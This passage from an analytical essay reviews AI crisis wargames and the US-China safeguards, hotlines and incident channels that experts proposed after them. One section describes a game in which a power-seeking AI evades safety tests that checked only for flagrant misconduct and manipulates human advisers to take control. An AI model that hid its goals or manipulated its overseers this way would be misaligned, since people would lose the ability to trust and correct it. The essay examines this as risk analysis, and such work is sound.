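No team in these games chose to hold back a finished system because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. The structure of the game may explain this better than ignorance, since many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk. Teams often reached radically transformative AI only on the last turn, so a team that waited might never get to use what it had spent the whole game building, whereas a real company would still exist after a six-month delay.

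A player's account of one Intelligence Rising game also supports this. A Chinese-led coalition gained a decisive advantage after a nuclear exchange with the United States. China's leader no longer had a serious rival, so he was able to delay fully deploying his system and spent years checking its safety first.

### An AI with goals of its own

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise makes the most powerful AI a participant, whereas in Intelligence Rising it is a prize that may turn out to be dangerous. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes the exercise as starting in a world where AI develops as fast as in AI 2027. In that forecast, AI becomes better than the best human researchers at building AI, and superhuman systems arrive by the end of 2027. AI 2027 has two endings, but players can reach others in the exercise, which is facilitated by a member of the team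 that wrote the forecast.

The person playing the AI draws its goals from a range of possibilities. These goals may match what its developers wanted, conflict with it, or do some of both. The other players, who represent governments, AI companies and groups concerned with safety, don't know which goals the AI has drawn. This is a better way to study loss of control than a scripted rebellion because the players have to decide how far to trust a system that may be trustworthy.

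One participant has described two sessions that differed in which government was unusually worried about AI and unusually capable. In the first, it was the American government, which led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, it was China's government, which found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players in that session behaved much as the participants expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

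The participant attributed the outcome to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence. If talks failed, it could expect to win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover, so China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could make no comparable threat or offer to an American government that didn't care about that risk. Even Brazil, an economic partner, wouldn't support China's proposal because it was afraid to oppose the United States.

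This is a useful challenge to the idea that one responsible great power would be enough. But the AI's goals could also change from game to game, so the humans may have won the first session partly because the AI had friendlier goals. The second session also began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so China had little time to build a coalition. One organiser thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again. A fair comparison would use several games with the same AI goals and starting date, and change only the country.

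The second session also shows how people could lose control of AI without an open revolt. The AI sought power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided. Meanwhile, everyone with influence came to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. Conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan became more important because a month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of the computing power that remained.

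The participant was unsure whether real AI would be as persuasive as it was in the game. No human player can argue with superhuman skill, so the organisers have to decide when an AI's persuasion works. If they make it work on nearly everyone, the AI will be very hard to beat, no matter which country is competent.

### How much did the designers put in?

The designers of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that they built some of its lessons into the rules. They made companies race ahead and cause problems for governments unless the governments took the initiative, so it is unsurprising that companies' progress outpaced governments in most games. Military, cyber and soft power can all count towards victory, so teams have a reason to accumulate them whatever they think about AI.

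The dice have a similar effect. When several teams deploy radically transformative AI, each rolls separately for safety, and a single failure spoils the ending. To use invented figures, if each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rolls are independent, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three. Under this rule, a race is more dangerous when several teams finish than when only one does, even if nobody cuts corners. This result is built into the game's rules, though it may well be true of the real world too.

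The facilitators' beliefs about politics also affect the results. The facilitators report that China's government could nationalise AI companies more easily than the American government, and that this often helped China. This advantage partly follows from their own rulings, which are reasonable guesses about the two countries. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require extra tests to represent opposition in Congress or challenges in court.

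The slowness of governments in these games is harder to interpret. Players on government teams often struggled to think of inventive policies. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" with ideas from research on governing advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out the games that used it. If government teams acted faster in those games, the slowness in the others may have come from asking amateurs to invent regulation in an afternoon. Real ministries have specialists for this, but parliaments and lawyers also slow them down.

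I would be wrong to dismiss everything as a product of the rules, however.

The players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually sat together and planned as one team, though nobody told them to. Before teams broke treaties, they were asked a question in private that they could have answered honestly. These choices are some evidence of how people behave under such incentives, but mostly of how Westerners behave when they play Chinese roles.

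The evidence for all these patterns also depends heavily on the memories of the three facilitators, who helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also regularly exchanged impressions over the years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They acknowledge these limits.

Agreement between the series also deserves some caution. All five of Intelligence Rising's conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, and many members of that movement work on AI risk. The donors to RAND's AGI centre include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on the same risks. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, but designers who share a view of the danger may write similar scenarios without any pressure.

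### What real progress has overtaken

Intelligence Rising's designers made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to shake players' confidence and partly so that world politics would still look familiar when powerful AI arrived. To their dismay, the faster timetable proved more accurate than their own estimates. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, so the feedback that drives the AI 2027 story is no longer purely hypothetical. Its forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 can't be judged yet. Its writers have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

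Intelligence Rising's choice of companies has held up less well. Its American companies were giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and the designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI. They now concede that the game underestimated start-ups. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with Google for the strongest public model. Because Microsoft stands in for OpenAI, players can't explore what happens when the two companies disagree.

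The designers also found it hard to represent companies that release their models for anyone to download. The best of these models are now Chinese and only some months behind the leading models. In the game, stealing a rival's research can decide the race on the last turn. Theft would still matter for the most advanced systems, but a government that fell behind could get fairly close by using a downloadable model.

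RAND's near-term scenarios have a different problem, which is that they become outdated. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, and RAND told players to assume that technology had not changed significantly since the day they played. That kept a two-hour exercise manageable, but AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The exercise was not a forecast, so it isn't a flaw that its worldwide attack did not happen. A group playing it today would need a new briefing on what agents can do and how defenders can use them.

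Governments' own scenarios become outdated in the same way. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, follows a set that the office developed in 2023 but did not publish until April 2025. Officials who relied on the earlier set when it was published were starting from a picture of AI that was about two years old.

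## What safeguards have the exercises led people to recommend?

RAND had yet to test whether the capabilities its players asked for would help, and few of the safeguards proposed for military AI have been tested that way. The best evidence comes from players who faced a crisis with a safeguard already in place. If experts thought of a safeguard while discussing an accident, the scenario may show that a problem exists, but not that the safeguard would solve it. Some of the most detailed proposals come from members of dialogues that hold games, but they argued for their ideas in essays that didn't rely on a game. Those ideas aren't findings of an exercise, though they may be just as good, since hotlines and rules for passing ships are much older than AI.

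### A crisis with the rules already in place

CNAS came closest to a real trial at a workshop in Washington in 2023. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is an attendee's account written for Founders Pledge, the charity that gave the project $100,000 and advised another fund to give the same amount for the workshop. Serving and former American officials, senior officers, scholars and experts from leading AI companies first looked for weaknesses in a draft paper on confidence-building measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Then Jacquelyn Schneider, whose programme at Hoover ran the game about a misfire in the Taiwan Strait, led them through a simulated crisis.

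In the scenario, it is 2030 and China is holding live-fire exercises in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft in the area, and war seems close. The organisers divided the participants into groups, told each group that different safeguards had been agreed beforehand, and asked how the crisis might unfold. It is unusual for a tabletop exercise to vary the safeguards.

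Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine officer who led the project, had found the measures by looking for gaps in existing agreements. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* sets out his reasoning. China and the United States signed a memorandum on safe encounters in 2014 and added rules for aircraft in 2015. They also follow a multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The definitions in the 2014 memorandum and the Code appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, a captain should not shine a laser at another ship's crew, but it does not prohibit blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. An uncrewed boat may also be unable to answer a call on the usual radio frequencies.

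Shugart describes three ways to close these gaps:

- The United States declares, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing agreements to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft.
- The two countries make small amendments so that the agreements explicitly cover uncrewed craft.
- They negotiate something more ambitious, which could include a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, a way to announce that a machine has "gone rogue", and areas where uncrewed craft must be unarmed during a crisis.

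The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such measures even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* calls this conclusion counterintuitive. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would also put some pressure on Beijing. American machines would not add to the confusion, so there would be fewer accidents even if Chinese machines still caused some.

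These are good reasons, but none of them depends on the exercise. The first also limits what the declaration can achieve. If the United States would program its craft that way anyway, a declaration only informs other countries about them, and it helps only if Chinese captains believe it. Shugart concedes that China might become more suspicious because the United States had moved first.

According to War on the Rocks, scenario exercises also indicate that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when governments may find uncrewed craft useful because they are expendable. A government that wants to show resolve can destroy a drone without killing anyone, and its rival can accept the loss more easily than the loss of a crew. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Rules that protected drones from interference would remove this option when both sides might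 want it.

Destroying a drone can serve as a limited step in escalation only if both sides agree on how serious it is. If one navy means it as a minor signal and the other treats it as an attack, the first navy has taken a major step towards war without intending to, which is called inadvertent escalation.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the final report, takes this finding into account. It recommends starting with the declaration, then making small amendments through existing naval talks, and only then seeking a broader agreement. At each stage, a government could suspend any of the measures whenever it chose, except the ban on nuclear weapons. This right to suspend fits what the players concluded, though Shugart might have included it anyway, since governments seldom accept military limits that they can't escape. But if a navy announces in a tense week that it no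 longer considers itself bound to leave the other side's drones alone, it will look as if it is about to attack them. Announcing this is still better than breaking the rules without notice, because it gives the other side some time to move its drones or ask what is going on.

A more basic limitation of the workshop was that every group began in a crisis already close to war. CNAS expects the measures to do most of their good in ordinary times, by preventing the collision that starts a crisis. To test this, the organisers would have had to play out months of routine encounters under different rules and count how many became dangerous. The groups also contained different people, so any contrast between them might reflect their members. The attendee mentions American and international experts but no Chinese delegation, although some participants had recently come from Track 2 talks and could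 say what they thought China would accept. The attendee thought that the exercise uncovered several ways to improve the draft. It is more reasonable to expect such improvements from one afternoon of play than an estimate of how much any measure would reduce the danger of war.

CNAS relies on history for evidence that such measures work. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, collisions and near-collisions between their navies became rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their soldiers fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs instead of guns. Soldiers on both sides were killed, but the lack of guns may have kept the number of deaths down.

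Measures like these help when both governments want to avoid a fight, but they do much less when one government wants a fight or wants to frighten its rival. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart notes that the pilot's conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. He doubts that extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft would have saved the drone, because the interference was deliberate. CNAS also warns that the injured side may treat a broken rule as a justification for escalating.

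### From accidents to testing standards

The role-play in Thailand between two invented countries convinced participants that a claim of accident needs earlier safety work to support it. The group's main recommendation is a set of 22 model practices for testing military AI, which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024. CNAS reports that they took nearly two years to agree on the text, which means they began more than a year before the Thailand meeting. The role-play therefore can't have started the project, though it may have affected particular clauses.

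The most likely example is a clause recommending that governments and international agencies consider setting standards for investigating and remedying "high consequence incidents", whether these occur in exercises or in real operations. The two invented countries had the same problem of what to do after an accident.

Other practices aim to prevent the accident. Suppose a navy has software that picks out hostile boats, and has tested it in its own coastal waters. Under the model practices, the navy would also test the software in conditions as close as possible to those it expects in use, including bad weather, unusual cases and enemy attempts to deceive it. Before sending the software to a crowded strait, the navy would check again for hazards created by the new setting. It would list the catastrophic errors the software might make, plan how to detect each one, and build in a safe mode to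 fall back to. The navy would keep testing after deployment, because updates and new data can change how the software behaves.

A navy that followed all these practices would probably have fewer accidents, but it might still be unable to prove that a particular incident was an accident. The experts call on states to publish "aspects of their processes and approaches" to testing, which need not include results. This would do little to convince a rival, because a government that had just fired on purpose could also publish a description of a careful testing procedure. Detailed records from the weapon itself would be more persuasive, but they would also show an enemy how to fool it. The experts did not resolve this conflict, and in many clauses they ask governments only to "consider" a measure.

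The practices also fit weapons better than everyday software. They call for special attention to language models, but they concern formally tested military systems. Before American forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship, an analyst had reportedly used a language model to write an intelligence report. A testing standard would have caught that error only if the armed forces counted an analyst's writing tool as a military system.

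An earlier text, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, has a weaker connection to scenarios. It came out of consultations among Chinese, American and other experts, including former officials and weapons designers. They wanted to find out whether a discreet group could set aside its governments' public positions and agree on limits before AI-enabled systems became too common to restrict. The Centre doesn't credit any game or scenario, so the code shouldn't be counted as a lesson from one. The code was more ambitious than the later testing practices because it sought limits on the weapons themselves. Experts from rival countries may find it easier to agree on how to check a weapon than on which weapons to give up.

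### Proposals that members argued for

The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue has produced the longest lists of safeguards, and its members argued for them without citing what happened in their games. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, proposed his safeguards in response to Sisson's four-phase model of an AI crisis. He wanted "no-regrets" steps worth taking even if the two countries could never fully check on each other.

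Several of Kahl's steps would give the two sides a common way to describe problems. The two sides would classify the ways AI-enabled systems fail and agree on what counts as an accidental or a deliberate disruption. They would exchange their testing principles, but not their computer code, and notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms. They would also have a standard procedure for telling each other when a system did something its owners had not intended.

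He also proposed two firmer promises. The first was that no weapon would fire without a person's explicit approval in peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. The second was that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications, the network leaders use to receive warning of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces.

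Kahl's first promise would have ruled out the president's order in Hoover's game to put a fleet's defences on automatic fire. Restricting the promise to peacetime makes it easier to accept. CNAS expects that any limits governments place on lethal autonomy will be "swept aside" in large-scale combat, when remote control stops working as each side tries to cut the other's communications.

Sun Chenghao, responding to the same model, wants the major powers to agree on "red lines", military uses of AI that everyone treats as taboo. Sun would vary the degree of human control with the task, requiring a person in or on the loop for nuclear command and the choice of human targets, while some surveillance and supply systems could eventually run without one. Sun also thinks governments should have to show that this control is real.

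Sun suggests practical steps including advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. The simulations would themselves be a safeguard, because officers from both countries would practise handling an accident together and would already know, in a real one, what the other side needed to hear. The unofficial dialogues do something similar with scholars and retired officials, but those people won't be on duty when a drone fires. Serving officers would learn more from a joint simulation, but they would also reveal more to the other side.

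The phrase "red lines" can also cause misunderstanding. In the same exchange, Xiao Qian uses it for sensitive areas in which the two countries can't cooperate, and warns governments not to keep expanding them. Two delegations could therefore announce that they agree on the importance of red lines when one means weapons that nobody should use and the other means topics they shouldn't discuss.

In September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented one American and one Chinese set of proposals. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes both. Sisson wants only humans to be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide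 on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, set up a military hotline for AI incidents, and have the two countries agree on one definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same term to excuse different amounts of autonomy.

Sisson's rule concerns who starts an attack, whereas Kahl's forbids any use of AI to interfere with nuclear command. If an American president personally ordered an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear warning network, he would comply with Sisson's rule but break Kahl's. A Chinese general whose screens had just gone blank would have to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming, whoever had given the order. Kahl's rule deals with that danger more directly, but armed forces will find it harder to accept because, as Sun notes, nuclear and conventional forces often share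 the same missiles, bombers and satellite links. An attack meant to blind ordinary warships could therefore break Kahl's rule by accident.

A definition of human control would also have to cover officers who dismiss correct advice from AI, as well as the more common worry that they will approve whatever it recommends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study of AI in nuclear command that included a tabletop exercise, found that participants heavily discounted information from AI decision aids. An officer with full authority over a decision could still get it wrong by dismissing a correct report that an apparent missile is a weather balloon. The finding may not hold now that people use AI far more, but requiring a human to decide does not prevent this kind of error.

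### What a rival can check

A boat's autonomy, like a ship's automatic-fire setting, depends mostly on software that a rival can't see. The same boat may switch from remote control to steering itself when it loses its radio link. The proposals therefore vary greatly in how much the other side could confirm.

| Safeguard | Connection with an exercise | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how uncrewed craft move and signal (CNAS) | Among the options behind the South China Sea exercise | Most of it: position, speed, lights and broadcasts |
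| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft (CNAS) | Among the same options | Very little without an inspection |
| Standards for investigating accidents (model practices) | The group also role-played an accident | Whatever the other government chooses to share |
| A person approves every shot in peacetime (Kahl) | Argued in an essay | The shot, but not who approved it |
| Only humans start cyberattacks on nuclear command (Sisson) | Argued in an essay | The damage, but not who started the attack |

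To find out whether a boat is autonomous, a navy would have to jam or harass it, which the proposed measures are supposed to discourage. Founders Pledge points out that once a war has begun and both sides are jamming communications, boats that need a pilot may stop working properly while autonomous ones carry on. CNAS mentions that a rival might deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it responds.

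CNAS recommends rules about behaviour. If every uncrewed boat must stay at least 500 metres (an invented figure) from a warship, a captain can check the distance on radar without knowing what is steering the boat. The rule is equally useful whether the boat is autonomous, remotely piloted or running on failed software. But the captain still can't tell from the rule whether the boat will shoot if he approaches it, which is probably what he most wants to know. CNAS lists orders about when to shoot among the things that nobody can readily verify, along with how a government would react to losing a drone.

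By that standard, the ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft is an odd choice. CNAS lists the presence of such weapons as hard to verify, and American policy is not to discuss whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. Yet the ban is the one measure that neither side could suspend. The best defence of it is probably that neither government has much reason to break it, since a drone can be captured and a commander would not want to lose a warhead that way. An agreement can survive without inspections if there is little to gain from cheating, but the ban would be less reassuring if that changed.

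Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". The same AI software can run on both civilian and military networks, and an outsider can hardly tell which military drones or satellites use it. An inspection thorough enough to find out would also show the inspectors weaknesses they could exploit.

The two governments also disagree about what inspections are for. According to CNAS, Western officials tend to see verification as a way to build trust, while China tends to want trust first. Chinese experts often think that inspections favour the stronger country, and some believe that the United States misused them against the Soviet Union. If each side insists on its own order, the two governments will never start. They could at least begin with rules about visible behaviour and advance notice of exercises, which don't require inspections.

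Promises that nobody can check still have some use. A navy that has pledged to keep a person in charge of every shot may train its crews accordingly and buy equipment that allows it, which lowers the chance of an accident. If an accident does happen, the pledge does little to convince a rival that the crew was following it.

### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Several exercises led people to something like an AI hotline, though no single game produced the idea. The participants in Thailand saw that a government would need to explain an accident to a suspicious rival. The China-Europe group, discussing software that misidentified civilian ships, noticed that countries had no standard way to report such a mistake to one another. Participants in the CNAS workshop discussed whether to share information through ordinary military contacts or a dedicated hotline. Shugart's report then recommended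 a means of signalling that an uncrewed craft was out of control. Kahl asked for standard procedures to follow after unintended effects, and Jiang for a dedicated military line. The exercises plausibly led to these proposals, but no published account credits Jiang's to a particular exercise.

In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious cyber activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. The first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

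Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such a line would work, because the existing one has not worked. Chinese officials refused to take calls from American officials when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in February 2023. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", and that junior officers cannot act on their own.

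Another explanation, from CNAS, is that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good behaviour and withholds them when displeased. Shugart adds in War on the Rocks that Chinese officials want to discourage American operations near China by making them seem riskier. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If officials are waiting for instructions, the leaders could approve some messages in advance, but a better phone line will make no difference if the silence is a deliberate way to apply pressure.

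The problem also depends on whose weapon misfired. If the weapon was American, an American officer has to deliver a message, and a written message can arrive even if nobody picks up the phone. Chinese leaders may not believe it, but they will have it when they meet. If the weapon was Chinese, someone in China has to contact the Americans, and by Freeman's account nobody will do so in time.

The Americans would then have to interpret the silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that they think the shot is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental. They expect a government that fired by accident to call within an hour 90 per cent of the time, and one that fired on purpose to call 50 per cent of the time. If an hour passes without a call, their estimate of the probability that the shot was deliberate rises from 50 to 83 per cent. But if Chinese officials actually call within an hour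 after only 10 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the silence should raise that estimate only to 51 per cent. A hotline could therefore make a crisis worse if the people waiting by it expect a quick call and don't know how slowly the other side decides.

Freeman's objection is strong against a hotline that requires a conversation, but weaker against one that carries short messages leaders have approved beforehand. "Under investigation" would be the easiest message to approve because sending it would admit nothing. A government that had fired on purpose could send it too, so it would prove little, but it might gain a few hours. Both sides would also need to be sure that a message was real. Kahl wants agreed ways to verify voices and texts, since AI can now imitate an official convincingly.

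Some messages can bypass the capitals. CNAS recommends radio frequencies on which uncrewed craft can communicate with nearby crews, where feasible. A signal that a craft is out of control could then reach a captain in seconds. This would help if a boat's steering failed or it lost contact with its operators, but not if its software misidentified a fishing boat as a warship with high confidence, because the system would detect no fault and so would not send a signal.

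A telephone call also could not interrupt Jiang's automated cyber exchange, which might be over before an officer reached the phone. The line would help only afterwards, while leaders were deciding whether to escalate further. It therefore depends on the other proposals, particularly those that leave the next step to a person, because a call cannot persuade anyone to hold back if the retaliation is also automatic.

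*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the White House has since announced an agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls in its title for a habit that equipment alone can't create. Organisers could test Freeman's objection by giving every group the same misfire and the same hotline, but requiring some of the Chinese teams to wait for their leaders' permission before using it. They could then see what the American teams do in the meantime.

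## Have governments acted on what the exercises suggested?

The channel for AI incidents that the White House announced in September 2026 resembles the hotlines that people had asked for after several exercises. But governments sometimes do what experts recommend without having listened to them. To conclude that an exercise influenced a decision, one would want evidence of three things:

1. The idea came out of the exercise before the government took it up.
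2. The officials who made the decision knew about it.
3. They would not otherwise have acted as they did.

Dates can show whether an exercise suggested an idea before a government acted on it, and a briefing paper or a list of attendees can often show that officials knew about the idea. It is much harder to establish what they would have done without the exercise. Researchers can only look for other causes of the decision and ask whether those would have been enough. An exercise may also have a smaller effect, such as bringing a decision forward or changing its details.

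Participants can say who met whom, but people tend to remember their own work as important, so a memo from the time is better evidence of why a government acted. Jacquelyn Schneider collects memos and conversations alongside the games in a wargaming archive at the Hoover Institution, to trace what she calls the "outer game", meaning why people held a game and how it affected policy.

Officials can know a game's results well and still ignore them. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, Schneider says that the 1964 Sigma game on Vietnam had top players and a realistic design, and that briefings on it reached the level of the defence secretary. It still had very little influence on President Johnson's decisions. War on the Rocks also finds little evidence that the Sigma series changed any important American decision about the war.

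### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a top-secret game about a war with the Soviet Union. The two people best placed to act on the results, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly played through stand-ins. Thomas Schelling, who led the umpires, had discussed such a game with Weinberger and Vessey's predecessor in November 1981. Weinberger agreed, but he worried that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, or that the press would find out and alert Moscow. An adviser, Phillip Karber, therefore played for him, and a retired general played for Vessey. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, relying largely on Karber and on Paul Bracken, who chronicled it.

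Several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. The American team followed NATO's actual doctrine. When the Soviet team invaded West Germany and began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited use of small nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after limited strikes. Instead, the Soviet team responded with nuclear weapons, both sides escalated, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war and half a billion deaths. The two sides had used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither trusted the other.

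According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey immediately abandoned several strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. If he is right, the case that Proud Prophet influenced policy is unusually strong, because the people in charge of the plans watched them fail in a way they had not expected. But the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report, without the findings or their implications for real policy, so outsiders can't check Bracken's account against it.

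American nuclear policy was also under other pressures, any of which could have made officials more cautious without a game. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes Reagan as one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War. He received his first full briefing on the war plans in February 1982, 16 months before play began. Minutes from December 1984, quoted in War on the Rocks, record that his goal was "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Congress was meanwhile fighting the administration over the MX missile and new missiles for Western Europe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*.

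NATO also kept its 1967 strategy, which the American team had followed, until 1991. Proud Prophet probably changed what a few people believed more than it changed official doctrine. Weinberger, the defence secretary, could learn from it without rewriting a war plan. Bracken has said elsewhere that Weinberger's main lesson was that the United States was badly unprepared for a crisis because it didn't understand how one would develop.

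### The Washington-Moscow hotline

Accounts of the hotline's origin differ. Schelling proposed a direct line between the superpowers in 1958, and *Red Alert*, a thriller from the same year, featured one. Some histories say the Soviets had already suggested the idea in 1954.

In September 1961, less than a month after the Berlin Wall went up, American officials played a crisis game about Berlin at Camp David. Schelling designed the game, which Schneider discusses in a talk for the Hoover Institution. Schelling had proposed a hotline three years earlier, so the idea can't have come from the game, but playing out a crisis might have convinced some officials that they needed one. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* reports that a presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but that neither the military nor the State Department approved. Whatever officials learned from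 the game did not overcome that opposition.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline. During the crisis, President Kennedy's advisers received contradictory letters from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and partly had to guess his intentions. Miller (2024), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes an American working paper from that December, which warned about mistaken assessments during a crisis and led to the hotline. According to *Nuclear Hotlines*, negotiators had raised the idea without success in 1958, but both governments found it attractive after the crisis. The Soviet acceptance surprised Washington. By the summer of 1963 the two countries had agreed on a link, which carried typed messages rather than speech.

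Schelling's proposal came first, and officials had certainly heard the idea by 1961, but they had turned it down and changed their minds only after a real crisis. The earlier work may still have helped, though much less than if it had persuaded governments to act, because they had a proposal ready when they became frightened enough to want one.

### Official talks on AI

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments would hold talks on AI. Unofficial US-Chinese dialogues had begun four or five years earlier, and some of the former officials in them were briefing their old colleagues. The dialogues may have helped put AI on the presidents' agenda, but both presidents had plenty of other reasons to raise it, since ChatGPT had been public for almost a year and China had just attended Britain's summit on AI safety. Participants would naturally believe that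 the dialogues had made the difference, but their recollections can't settle the question without a document from before the meeting that connects the agenda to the dialogues.

The official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Little of what the unofficial groups had learned about getting past prepared positions seems to have reached the official talks. One meeting is weak evidence of this, though, and ministries may have chosen their delegates for unrelated reasons.

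In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is probably the official step that most resembles something from the scenarios. The Brookings and Tsinghua group had discussed AI and the use of nuclear weapons in its first set of cases, and its members had repeatedly stressed keeping a human in the loop.

But the two governments already leaned that way. The United States had made human control of nuclear use its policy in 2022. China's 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, had warned that the technology might deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side favored the restraint for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. This explanation fits the documents better than the idea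 that officials learned the lesson from a game. Unofficial talks could still have helped by showing each government that the other would agree, but no public document shows that they did.

The official talks restarted after an alarming announcement by the AI company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, it said that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for efforts to restart the talks. Anthropic set up a programme to help organisations protect their systems, but it included no Chinese institutions, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

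Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". As with the hotline in 1962, experts had recommended something similar for years, and governments became interested after a real event. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

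### The incident line

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry instead said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

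As the summit closed, Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had produced no formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The two governments then issued separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, but under different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text contains no reference to such an agreement.

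The difference in names may be harmless, since both governments seem to mean the same technology. A disagreement about what counts as an incident would matter more, and the sentences announcing the channel don't define the term. The unofficial groups had spent years on this kind of problem, so if their work had shaped the agreement, one might expect a shared definition, or at least a plan to write one.

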